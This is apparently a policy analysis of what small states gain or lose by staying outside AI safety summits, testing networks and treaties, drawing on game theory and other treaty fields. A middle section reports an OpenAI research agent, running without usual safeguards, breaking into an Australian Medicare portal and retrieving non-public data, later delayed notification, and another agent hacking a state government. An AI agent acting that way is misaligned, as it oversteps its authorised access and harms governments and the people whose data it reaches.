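A small state loses little by not signing a declaration. The summit texts so far give signatories no money, no access to models and no right to information, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late without any visible penalty. A state loses more by staying outside the shared technical work, where officials learn to test models and agree on testing methods. Australia is a good case for judging the value of signing, because it has signed every summit text and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

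### A say in the wording

How much a state loses by missing the drafting talks depends on what it would have achieved there, and nobody seems to have documented a small state changing a summit text.

Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a reason to doubt that a seat is enough. It describes senior officials from developing countries who took part in the agency's decisions while their own countries had few trained specialists to support them. It also describes the General Assembly's vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI, in which absent delegations outnumbered the abstentions and votes against combined. Small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others. The article interprets these absences as quiet dissatisfaction. That may be true of some, but a mission with a handful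 of diplomats can also miss a vote because it has too few people to attend.

Absent countries will lose more if the agreements begin to have more practical effect. A country loses almost nothing by having no say in a vague sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, but an agreed definition of a reportable AI incident would determine which failures its government learns about.

### What the institute network does

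The network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, not including New Zealand, and has run three joint tests.

American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes. They wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same answer. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on three public benchmarks, including a set of school maths problems that was far too easy for it. The Singaporean team's first maths score was 89.9 per cent, more than five points below the American one. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers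 and how long they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, almost the same as the American 96.4.

The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia and Kenya were among the other participants, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

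The third exercise tested agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest so far. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents behaved safely only about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. The network warns that the dataset was small and that the two tests used different models. It also tried using AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers on roughly a quarter of the cases, usually by being too lenient.

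None of this gave members secret knowledge about unreleased models. The first test used an open model and public questions, and the cybersecurity part of the third used two open-source models. The network published the main results of both.

A non-member misses practice in testing models, as well as tests in its own language. The model in the first test did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. In the third, Kenyan participants translated tasks and reviewed the results, and the nine languages included Swahili but no Pacific language. A government that wants to know whether a model's safeguards hold in Samoan or te reo Māori will probably have to find out for itself, without colleagues to catch the kind of mistake that the Singaporean team made.

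### Influence on technical standards

NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guide to good practice, is public. An absent country can therefore use the methods as soon as a member can, though it had no part in choosing them.

Members don't have equal influence either. AISI notes that the guide builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST, the American standards agency. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST presents an earlier list of agreed practices as reflecting its own drafts and promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A small country that joined now would find that the US government had already written much of the text.

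Still, smaller members have contributed to the network's work. Singapore's institute wrote its paper on testing a whole AI system as people use it, rather than the model alone. That is a useful subject for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad. The French institute wrote about what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and staff are short, as they usually are in a small state.

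The guide is advice to outside evaluators, so for now a non-member loses only modest influence. Absence would matter much more if a large market made the guide's methods a condition of sale.

### The expert panel, where New Zealand has a seat

New Zealand has a seat on the expert panel that advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its nominee in July 2025 was Gill Jolly, chief science adviser at New Zealand's business ministry, according to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*.

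That list describes the panel as drawn from "the 30 nations that were invited to the UK AI Safety Summit". The 30 are the 28 countries that attended Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand. This is the closest thing to official confirmation that Britain invited New Zealand in 2023. It also suggests that invited countries got a seat whether or not they attended or signed. Mexico has a nominee, although it has never been on the Bletchley list. Fiji and most other countries have no nominee.

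A seat on the panel gives a country limited influence. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the report recommends no particular policy (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Some governments have been slow to fill their seats. Australia was still "awaiting nomination" in July 2025, though Liming Zhu, a researcher at its national science agency, later represented it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, *International AI safety report 2026*). The United States had a nominee that July, but the 2026 report does not list it among the countries on the panel. Governments outside the panel can read the finished report for free.

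### Early access to models

Access to a model before its release depends on the company that built it and, increasingly, on the government of the country where that company is based. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, coordinates the institute network and has the best-funded government institute in the field, but even that institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

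Those agreements did not hold throughout September 2026. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but its director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House then asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

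By October, the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sounded cautious. He said a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If Britain holds its access on those terms, a small state cannot expect to gain access by signing a declaration. A contract with a developer would be firmer, although an order from the American government could override it, as happened in June when one cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. A small state can make itself useful to developers by employing people who are good at finding faults in models. Without such people, it could do little with early access even if a company offered it.

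### Notice of incidents and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. By then Australia had signed all five summit texts, Australian researchers had taken part in the second and third joint tests, and the country had opened its own AI Safety Institute early in 2026.

Ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. (Some early reports gave the date as 18 July.) After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence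 that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare payments, keeps for security tip-offs. Nobody there looked at the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the portal offline. Four days later, the agency had not spoken to Australia's AI Safety Institute when an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether it had, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

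The table divides the three months by cause.

| Stage | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents, by choice or by law |
| From the record to the email | 29 days | A deadline in a law or contract |
| From the email to Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days | An agreed contact point and clearer rules within the government |

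The Bletchley Declaration could not have shortened any of these stages. It encourages companies to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but it does not mention telling a government that a model has broken into its computers.

A better declaration could have helped with the last nine days. Governments could agree, without a treaty, to name one office that developers should call and to pass the news on to one another. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If there had been a published contact, the email would probably have reached the right person on the first day.

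The 29-day wait is a different problem. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. A company that can decide for itself when it knows enough has an incentive to wait, and only a law or a contract can take that decision away. A contract would bind only the companies that sign it. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon supported the idea at the hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He had come to apologise and was unlikely to oppose it, but a country with a large market can pass such a law whether or not companies support it. New Zealand could too, but it would have less leverage over a foreign company.

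A reporting rule doesn't help while the company is unaware of the breach. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered this breach without OpenAI's email. Albanese said the inquiry would look at how his own security agencies had missed it (WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026).

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents, with no sign that those in signatory countries were told first. Its practice changed only after the public row. When another agent hacked the government of New South Wales, an Australian state that has never signed a summit text, in the autumn, the company reported it within 48 hours. Australia gained no obvious benefit from its five signatures, though this is only one company's conduct in a year when everybody was improvising.

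### How Singapore, Kenya and Rwanda gained a place

Singapore gained its place by helping to run the joint tests. Its institute was one of the three that ran the first test, then co-led the second and led half of the third. CNA reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was pleased in September that an OpenAI article on safety standards had singled out the institute. Singapore is rich and has a capable civil service, so its example may be more useful to New Zealand than to Tonga.

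Kenya is a better example for poorer countries. It was invited to Bletchley partly because the British hosts wanted signatories from every continent, and it then set up an institute that joined the network. In the third test, its institute supplied new tasks and tools as well as translations, and helped read the transcripts of the cybersecurity runs, which only Britain, Australia and the EU carried out. Reading transcripts takes trained people and time but very little computing power, so a small institute can do it.

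Rwanda has no institute in the network, but it has a seat on the report's panel. Its nominee, Crystal Rugege, runs the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which specialises in technology policy. Rwanda also co-chaired a working group in New Delhi. It seems to have concentrated a few capable people on a few subjects and made them easy to find.

However, all three countries were invited to the Bletchley summit, and nobody can say how they would have fared if they hadn't been. A Pacific government that copied Kenya's approach today would first need an invitation.

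### Other routes for absent countries

New Zealand's best alternative is the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. On 23 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies jointly warned that frontier AI was helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal four days earlier, but none of the five seems to have known. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, added in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers, but did not say whether it had access to unreleased models.

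The partnership therefore covers part of what New Zealand misses by having no institute. But it is limited to security, so it would not test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It also did not bring Australia early notice, and it is closed to Fiji, Samoa and almost every other country.

The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore founded at the United Nations in 1992, is much more open. Singapore and Rwanda used it in 2024 to launch an AI playbook that collects small governments' experience with AI policy. The playbook can save a ministry months of work, but it does not give the ministry access to a frontier model.

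Small states can share a seat through a regional body. The EU has a seat in the institute network and another on the report's panel, so Estonia is indirectly represented in both. Neither the African Union nor any Pacific body has an institute in the network. Before the November election, New Zealand's Labour Party promised to align AI standards with Australia and work with Pacific countries on safety and security (FutureFive, *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected*, 2026). Labour cannot carry this out, but another government could adopt the idea cheaply.

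States could also pool their testing. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding to pay for a secretariat and help under-resourced members join working groups. The same approach could work for countries outside the network. For example, several Pacific states could employ one small team to test widely used models in their languages and report to all of them. New Zealand or Australia could host the team.

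### The case for staying out

A small state can make a reasonable case for staying out. The safety report and the testing guide are free. If British testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, the fix usually reaches users in New Zealand too. Officials who skip a summit can spend the week on other work, and New Zealand officials have complained that there are too many technology groups. A government can also wait to see which rules work and copy those.

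Rules have also spread to countries that did not write them. Adan gives two examples in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*: the EU's data protection law, which influenced laws elsewhere, and the global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. She presents them as an argument for small forums, although she favours wider ones. They could reassure an absent state, since it would get a tested rule without having to draft it.

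The weakest argument for staying out is that it preserves a government's freedom. Signing a declaration doesn't reduce that freedom, and New Zealand signed four while writing no AI regulations. Staying out protects a country's freedom only if the text would bind it or a powerful partner would treat its signature as a promise.

The argument from other people's work is better, but it applies only to work that is public. Incident reports and early test results often are not. Adan also warns that early agreements can lock in features that make it much harder for others to join later, and a latecomer with a small market will have trouble getting them changed. (Whether an agreement survives when too many states wait for the others is a separate problem, which economists have studied formally.)

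A state that relies on other countries' tests also needs someone who can judge them. In the network's first exercise, the British and American teams gave the same model the same reading test, and their scores differed by more than nine points because they wrote their instructions differently. A government with no evaluators of its own would not know which score to believe, or whether either applied to the way its hospitals use the model.

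## Does leaving countries out make an agreement weaker or stronger?

Leaving a country out weakens an agreement if that country could cause the harm the members want to prevent, or could host companies that might cause it. If it could do neither, its absence does little harm, and may even help if its government would have insisted on weaker rules. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory for agreements on pollution and trade. They still disagree about whether to start with a few committed countries or with as many as possible.

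### Why the group stays small in Barrett's model

No authority can force a sovereign state to join an agreement, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. Economists check this with two tests, which *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A group is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

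In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to treaties. Suppose a country gives up 1 unit of benefit to act on a shared problem, and each country's action gives every country 0.3 units, including those that do nothing. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 0.7. If ten countries all act, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. All ten would like that result, but none has a reason to act on its own.

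If some of the countries sign a treaty, they decide together whether to act and carry out what they decide. The countries that don't sign each decide alone, so they never act.

| Signatories | Gain to each if all signatories act | Gain to each outsider | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 | The three do better by not acting |
| 4 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 | The four act; nobody gains by leaving or joining |
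| 5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 | A member gains by leaving, and gets 1.2 outside |
| 10 | 3.0 − 1 = 2.0 | (none left) | A member gains by leaving, and gets 2.7 outside |

If one of the four leaves, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each by carrying on, so they stop and every country gets nothing, including the leaver, which was getting 0.2 as a member. A fifth country gets 1.2 outside the agreement and would get only 0.5 inside, so it stays out.

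The stable group size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here, 1 ÷ 0.3 is about 3.33, so the group has four members. The formula doesn't include the number of countries in the world, so the group stays at four whether there are ten countries or 190, but its share of the possible gain shrinks as that number rises. With ten countries, the four produce a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20, or 40 per cent. With 190, they produce 224 out of a possible 10,640, or about 2 per cent.

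A threat by all ten signatories to stop if any of them left would not be credible. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. If one country left, the other nine would each gain 1.7 by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would agree to carry on and let the leaver have its free ride. A country thinking of leaving can work this out beforehand.

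A larger benefit makes the stable group smaller. If each act gave every country 0.6 instead of 0.3, the group would shrink to two, because two countries could profitably carry on alone. All 190 would sign only if each act gave every country barely more than 0.005, and the gain to the whole world would then be about 1 at most. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can keep every country fully cooperating only when there is little to gain from cooperation. On this reasoning, a long list of signatories is an achievement but also a warning that the treaty may gain little, unless something else, such as a trade penalty, holds the members together.

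Barrett assumed that members comply, so cheating plays no part in the result. The group is small because outsiders get the benefit for free.

### The assumptions behind the number four

Four follows from the numbers chosen, and it is no forecast for AI. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists had based their consensus on small groups on examples with particular formulas. Barrett called his own analysis abstract. At least four of his assumptions matter here:

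- All countries are identical, so the model cannot distinguish between losing the United States and losing Samoa.
- Members cannot keep the benefit to themselves. This suits the climate or the ozone layer, but a group that shares confidential test results can withhold them from outsiders.
- Members cannot pay others to join or punish them for staying out.
- An outsider gains by doing nothing, and has no way to gain by working against the agreement.

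Changing one assumption can change how many countries sign. In the basic model, as *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* describes it, no more than three countries sign, but adding international trade can produce much larger stable groups. A larger group is better only if it also cuts emissions by more. Barrett found that a threat to restrict trade can hold a group together when a threat to stop cooperating would fail.

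For frontier AI, the fourth assumption looks the least realistic. A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money, but one that stays out of an agreement to slow AI development might overtake the countries that joined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this as a race between two sides. If both keep to an agreement, the balance of power stays roughly the same and they avoid the major risks. If one side defects, the race restarts and that side may have a head start. The agreement is therefore more stable when a defector would get a smaller head start and when both sides are more afraid of a catastrophe in the race, and recruiting a hundred more countries would not change either of these.

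### When one uncontrolled developer is enough

Some AI risks depend on the least careful actor. Economists call these weakest-link problems. Adan gives the example of biological design tools, AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon. If one country fails to stop a developer from publishing such a tool, people everywhere can download it, however strict the other countries are.

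Suppose that n states have developers capable of causing the harm, and that each state keeps its own developers under control with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

- two states: 0.81
- five states: 0.59
- ten states: 0.35

A record that looks good for each country separately gives ten countries together only about one chance in three.

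Only states with capable developers belong in this calculation, so which countries are missing can matter more than how many. In the five-state case, suppose one state stays outside the agreement and its chance of controlling its developers falls to 0.5. The probability that all five succeed then drops from 0.59 to 0.33. The absence of the world's other 188 countries would not change that probability.

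The incentives differ from those in Barrett's model too. Suppose that ten states must each spend 1 to control their developers, and that each gets 3 if all ten succeed but nothing if any fails. No state can free-ride, because it would lose its own benefit by failing. A state that is certain the other nine will comply gains 2 by acting. If it gives each of them a 0.9 chance of complying, the probability that all nine comply is only 0.39, and its expected benefit of 1.16 barely exceeds the cost. At 0.88 each, the expected benefit falls to 0.95, and the state does better not to act. A small loss of trust can therefore end cooperation that every member wanted. Inspections would help more than extra signatures here. If they raised each state's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that all ten complied would rise from 0.35 to 0.90.

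The calculation overstates the risk in two ways. First, a state's failure to control its developers does not always lead to disaster. If only one failure in ten led to harm, the chance that ten states would all avoid harm would be about 0.90. Second, the calculation assumes that each state complies or fails independently of the others. Rival governments watch each other and may keep or break their promises together, in which case the chance that all ten comply could be as high as 0.9.

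### Which states matter for frontier AI

Two countries matter far more than the rest for training frontier models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power in AI chips supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An agreement between these two countries alone could cover more than four-fifths of this computing power, while an agreement among every country except the United States would miss nearly three-quarters of it.

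The American share of new computing power is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its share of computing power was smaller because its chips were weaker on average. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

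No third country comes close to China in computing power, though the figures for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using older Epoch data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds because China publishes little about its systems. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States a lead over China of about 16 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 in Epoch's figures for new supply, presumably because it counts something different.

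A data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of the largest systems remotely, through cloud services. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five companies are American, so the American government can regulate some computing power outside its borders through them.

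Taiwan also has leverage over frontier AI through chip production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan is on none of the five summit lists, and because China claims the island, a host that wants China's signature can hardly invite it. An agreement to limit the supply of chips would still need Taiwan's cooperation, even if Taiwan didn't sign it.

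Countries with large markets matter to an agreement because developers want to sell there. A developer can ignore the rules of a country where it sells little, but would hesitate to give up the European Union. If a large market is outside the agreement, a company that breaks the rules can also still sell there. Most small states have no frontier developer, chip factory or large market, so they are most likely to matter by hosting data centres.

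### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to a country outside the agreement. Suppose the members of an agreement stop 100 risky training runs, and developers move 40 of them to a country with no rules. The agreement has still prevented 60. But if poor safeguards there make each run three times as dangerous, those 40 carry as much risk as 120 did at home, and the agreement has made the world less safe.

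American export controls on AI chips have shown how fast computing can move between countries. The controls are one country's policy to hold back a rival, not a safety agreement, but they gave the affected companies the same reason to look for a country outside the rules as a safety agreement would. As Washington tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country.

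*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, estimates that rented computing abroad made up about a fifth of China's total in November 2026. It was about a third of what China could use to train its most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk warns that its totals are illustrative, but even if they overstate the true figures by half, those few sites matter more to frontier AI than whether most governments sign an agreement.

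Smugglers also bring chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Malaysia's absence from the Bletchley Declaration made no difference to the agreement's strength, because the declaration doesn't restrict any activity that could move to a country outside it. Malaysia's absence from a binding agreement on training frontier models would leave a large gap, because restricted training could move there.

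The American government decided to close the gap itself. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. The rule also covers chips already installed, if a foreign data centre later starts renting them to such a company. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

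A country that controls a scarce component can therefore make up for another country's absence without asking it to sign anything. This depends on enforcement, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly. It also sees a possible loophole in the rule's exemption for systems that recommend videos or products. The approach works mostly in one direction, because Malaysia can't put conditions on a data centre in Tennessee the way Washington can on chips in Johor.

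An absent small state would matter if a developer had a reason to move there and could do so quickly. A strict rule at home might be such a reason, but no country in the summit process has agreed to one. Speed depends mainly on electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a site gets power affects investors' returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A country with spare power and quick permits could therefore become relevant within one or two summits. New Zealand hopes to attract data centres, but it would become relevant only if someone built one there large enough for frontier training and the American government allowed the chips to be exported.

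Many more small states already matter for harms that require little computing power. Adan notes that biological design tools need comparatively little of it, so the resources to build a harmful one may already exist in many countries. An agreement on such tools would need far more members than one on training frontier models.

### Depth against participation

An agreement is deep if it makes its members do what they would not have done anyway. Political scientists have long argued that there is a trade-off between depth and wide membership, because every government that joins must accept the terms. Gilligan (2004) gives the example of the European Community, whose six founders agreed on close integration in the Treaty of Rome. They could not have done so if less enthusiastic countries had also had to consent.

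Invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that five countries would accept a duty worth 10 units of effort, three would accept 6 and two would accept only 2. If all members must have the same duty, then:

- the five keenest countries alone would contribute 50
- eight countries would contribute 48, at 6 each
- all ten would contribute 20, at 2 each

Doubling the membership from five to ten cuts the total by more than half. This trade-off comes from requiring every member to accept the same duties. If each country took on what it was willing to accept, the ten would contribute 72 in total, more than any of the three groups with equal duties. Different duties would make sense for frontier AI anyway. The United States could promise to test models before release, Malaysia to check who rents its data centres, and Samoa to pass on reports of incidents.

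The totals also count a unit of effort the same in every country. If the two reluctant countries were the United States and China, the deep agreement among the other five or eight would regulate very little frontier development. A shallow agreement that both accepted might achieve more, as long as it changed something they do.

### Starting small or including many early

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue for starting an agreement with few members. They study the standards for admitting states and the order and speed in which states join. Gilligan quotes their claim that large agreements that begin with few members "will tend to become deeper in a cooperative sense" than those that begin with many. The keenest states can write strict rules before others join. A less keen state that arrives later must accept those rules or stay out, having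 missed the chance to bargain for weaker ones.

This requires the states that want an agreement to be roughly the same as the states whose activities it needs to cover. That was true in Europe because the six founders wanted to integrate their own economies, but it is mostly not true of AI. The governments behind the Finnish and Norwegian letter could write excellent rules for one another, but without the United States and China, those rules would leave most frontier development untouched.

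Countries that might join later also need a reason to do so. In Barrett's model they have none, because the fifth country is permanently better off outside. Barrett adds that if countries choose in turn, the early ones refuse and leave the last few to act. With ten countries and the numbers used above, the first six would stay out, knowing that the last four would then have to act. A small agreement therefore grows only if members get something that outsiders do not.

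*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such inducements, including a joint research laboratory and a share of AI technology for states far from the frontier. Under one proposal, states certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that are not certified. This would put heavy pressure on New Zealand or Kenya, which buy most of their AI abroad, but much less on the United States, which makes its own. Unless the restrictions also cover chips, they would therefore put the most pressure on the countries whose absence matters least.

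Finally, countries that join later must not be able to reopen the rules. The AI summits don't prevent this, because each host drafts a new text, but a treaty with fixed entry conditions could.

In a GovAI post written before the Bletchley summit, Adan argues for including many countries early. She accepts that a small group can agree faster and that, for now, most of the risk comes from a few countries. Her main argument is that AI capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper and technical knowledge circulates, so rules that leave out most countries will probably fail eventually.

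Three years later, this premise is half right. Finished models spread quickly. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, and most Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download. But the ability to train a new frontier model has hardly spread, and the rising American share of new chips suggests it may be becoming more concentrated. Early inclusion therefore matters more for an agreement on the misuse of existing models than for one on training new ones.

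Adan also expects countries that take part early to stay committed. The record since 2023 gives this little support. China and Nigeria signed at Bletchley but were absent from later texts, while several countries that did not attend Bletchley joined the September letter. But none of these texts was binding, so they are a poor test of whether countries would stay committed to rules that require them to give something up.

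She cites two failed economic agreements, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, as examples of early exclusion doing damage. She says only that they "seemingly" faltered because rich countries had shut others out. Both also met strong opposition inside the countries that negotiated them.

It is also plausible that poorer countries will refuse to join later if the first texts treat the spread of AI mainly as a danger, because they may see those texts as a barrier to development. Consulting these countries early would take little effort and would not require giving each of them a veto. A small group could publish its draft, ask for comments and let outsiders take on lighter duties from the start.

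Adan's last practical worry is that excluded countries will join a rival coalition. She mentions China's efforts to win over developing countries and an AI study group within BRICS. But the study group already existed when Britain sent its invitations, and Brazil, China and India, all BRICS members, still came to Bletchley. A rival coalition would do more harm if each side made its members choose between them, or if a company could escape one group's rules by moving its training to a country in the other.

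## What do other treaty fields show about partial and fragmented agreements?

In other fields, some agreements among a few countries spread to almost the whole world, and others collapsed before they took effect. The ones that spread gave outsiders money or made it expensive to stay out. Overlapping agreements seem to do the most harm when major powers support rival ones with conflicting rules. Most of the research is on environmental treaties, and it covers who joins them much better than what they achieve.

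### When overlapping agreements conflict

In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) observe that every subject of world politics is fragmented to some degree. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties at the time, did not include the United States and Somalia. Biermann and colleagues therefore ask how fragmented a subject is, and distinguish three types of fragmentation.

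| Type | Links between institutions | Basic rules | Position of the main countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Integrated | All support the same institutions | Ozone layer |
| Cooperative | A core institution, with the others loosely tied to it | Do not conflict | Some stay outside the core but cooperate with it | Climate change |
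| Conflictive | Largely unrelated institutions | Conflict | Major countries support different institutions | Plant genetic resources |

The ozone agreements consist of the Vienna Convention of 1985, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and a series of amendments. A government could ratify the protocol and skip the later amendments, so by 2009 the agreements had five different sets of members. These differences in membership did little harm because the convention and the protocol set the terms for everything added later, and they had no significant rival.

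Plant genetic resources, such as the seeds that breeders use, are a much worse case. The Convention on Biological Diversity affirms that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), strengthens patents and similar rights. The United States did not ratify the biodiversity convention. Supporters of each approach then added regional and bilateral agreements that favoured it, and some of those between rich and developing countries went further than TRIPS.

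International climate policy had features of all three types. Almost every country belonged to the UN climate convention, but the United States stayed out of its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries. In 2007 it also launched separate talks among the largest economies, which the European Union threatened to boycott unless that year's UN conference in Bali succeeded. Biermann and colleagues still call the overall arrangement cooperative, mainly because most of the newer initiatives acknowledged the UN process.

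They find no convincing case for conflictive fragmentation, and both costs and benefits in the cooperative type. They review other people's arguments and do not measure how well each type performs. Some of those arguments had little evidence behind them. For example, they note only limited empirical support for the fear that countries will compete to lower their environmental standards.

Their best quantitative evidence comes from economic models of climate policy, in which a more fragmented system costs more because a smaller number of countries must each make deeper emissions cuts. The first cuts in any country are usually the cheapest, so spreading cuts across many countries lowers the total cost. In a later formal model, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow agreements also do better than narrow, deep ones, even though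 they don't last as long. *Governance Fragmentation*, a later chapter by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, still introduces the degree of fragmentation as something that "might influence performance".

### Would a single agreement do better?

A single agreement may be better in principle but out of reach. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) argue that it is unfair to compare a messy set of real institutions with an ideal treaty that governments would never accept. They prefer to compare it with the kind of comprehensive treaty that governments do accept, such as the Kyoto Protocol, which had many members but was, in their view, largely symbolic.

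Other treaty fields also show how a single institution can become hard to reform. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, companies could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and receive credits for them. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. The flaw was well known, but UN members found it very hard to fix, and many wanted more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan asked for over a decade to join the countries with emission targets so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the other members did not let it. The climate convention also went years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimous consent and oil exporters refused.

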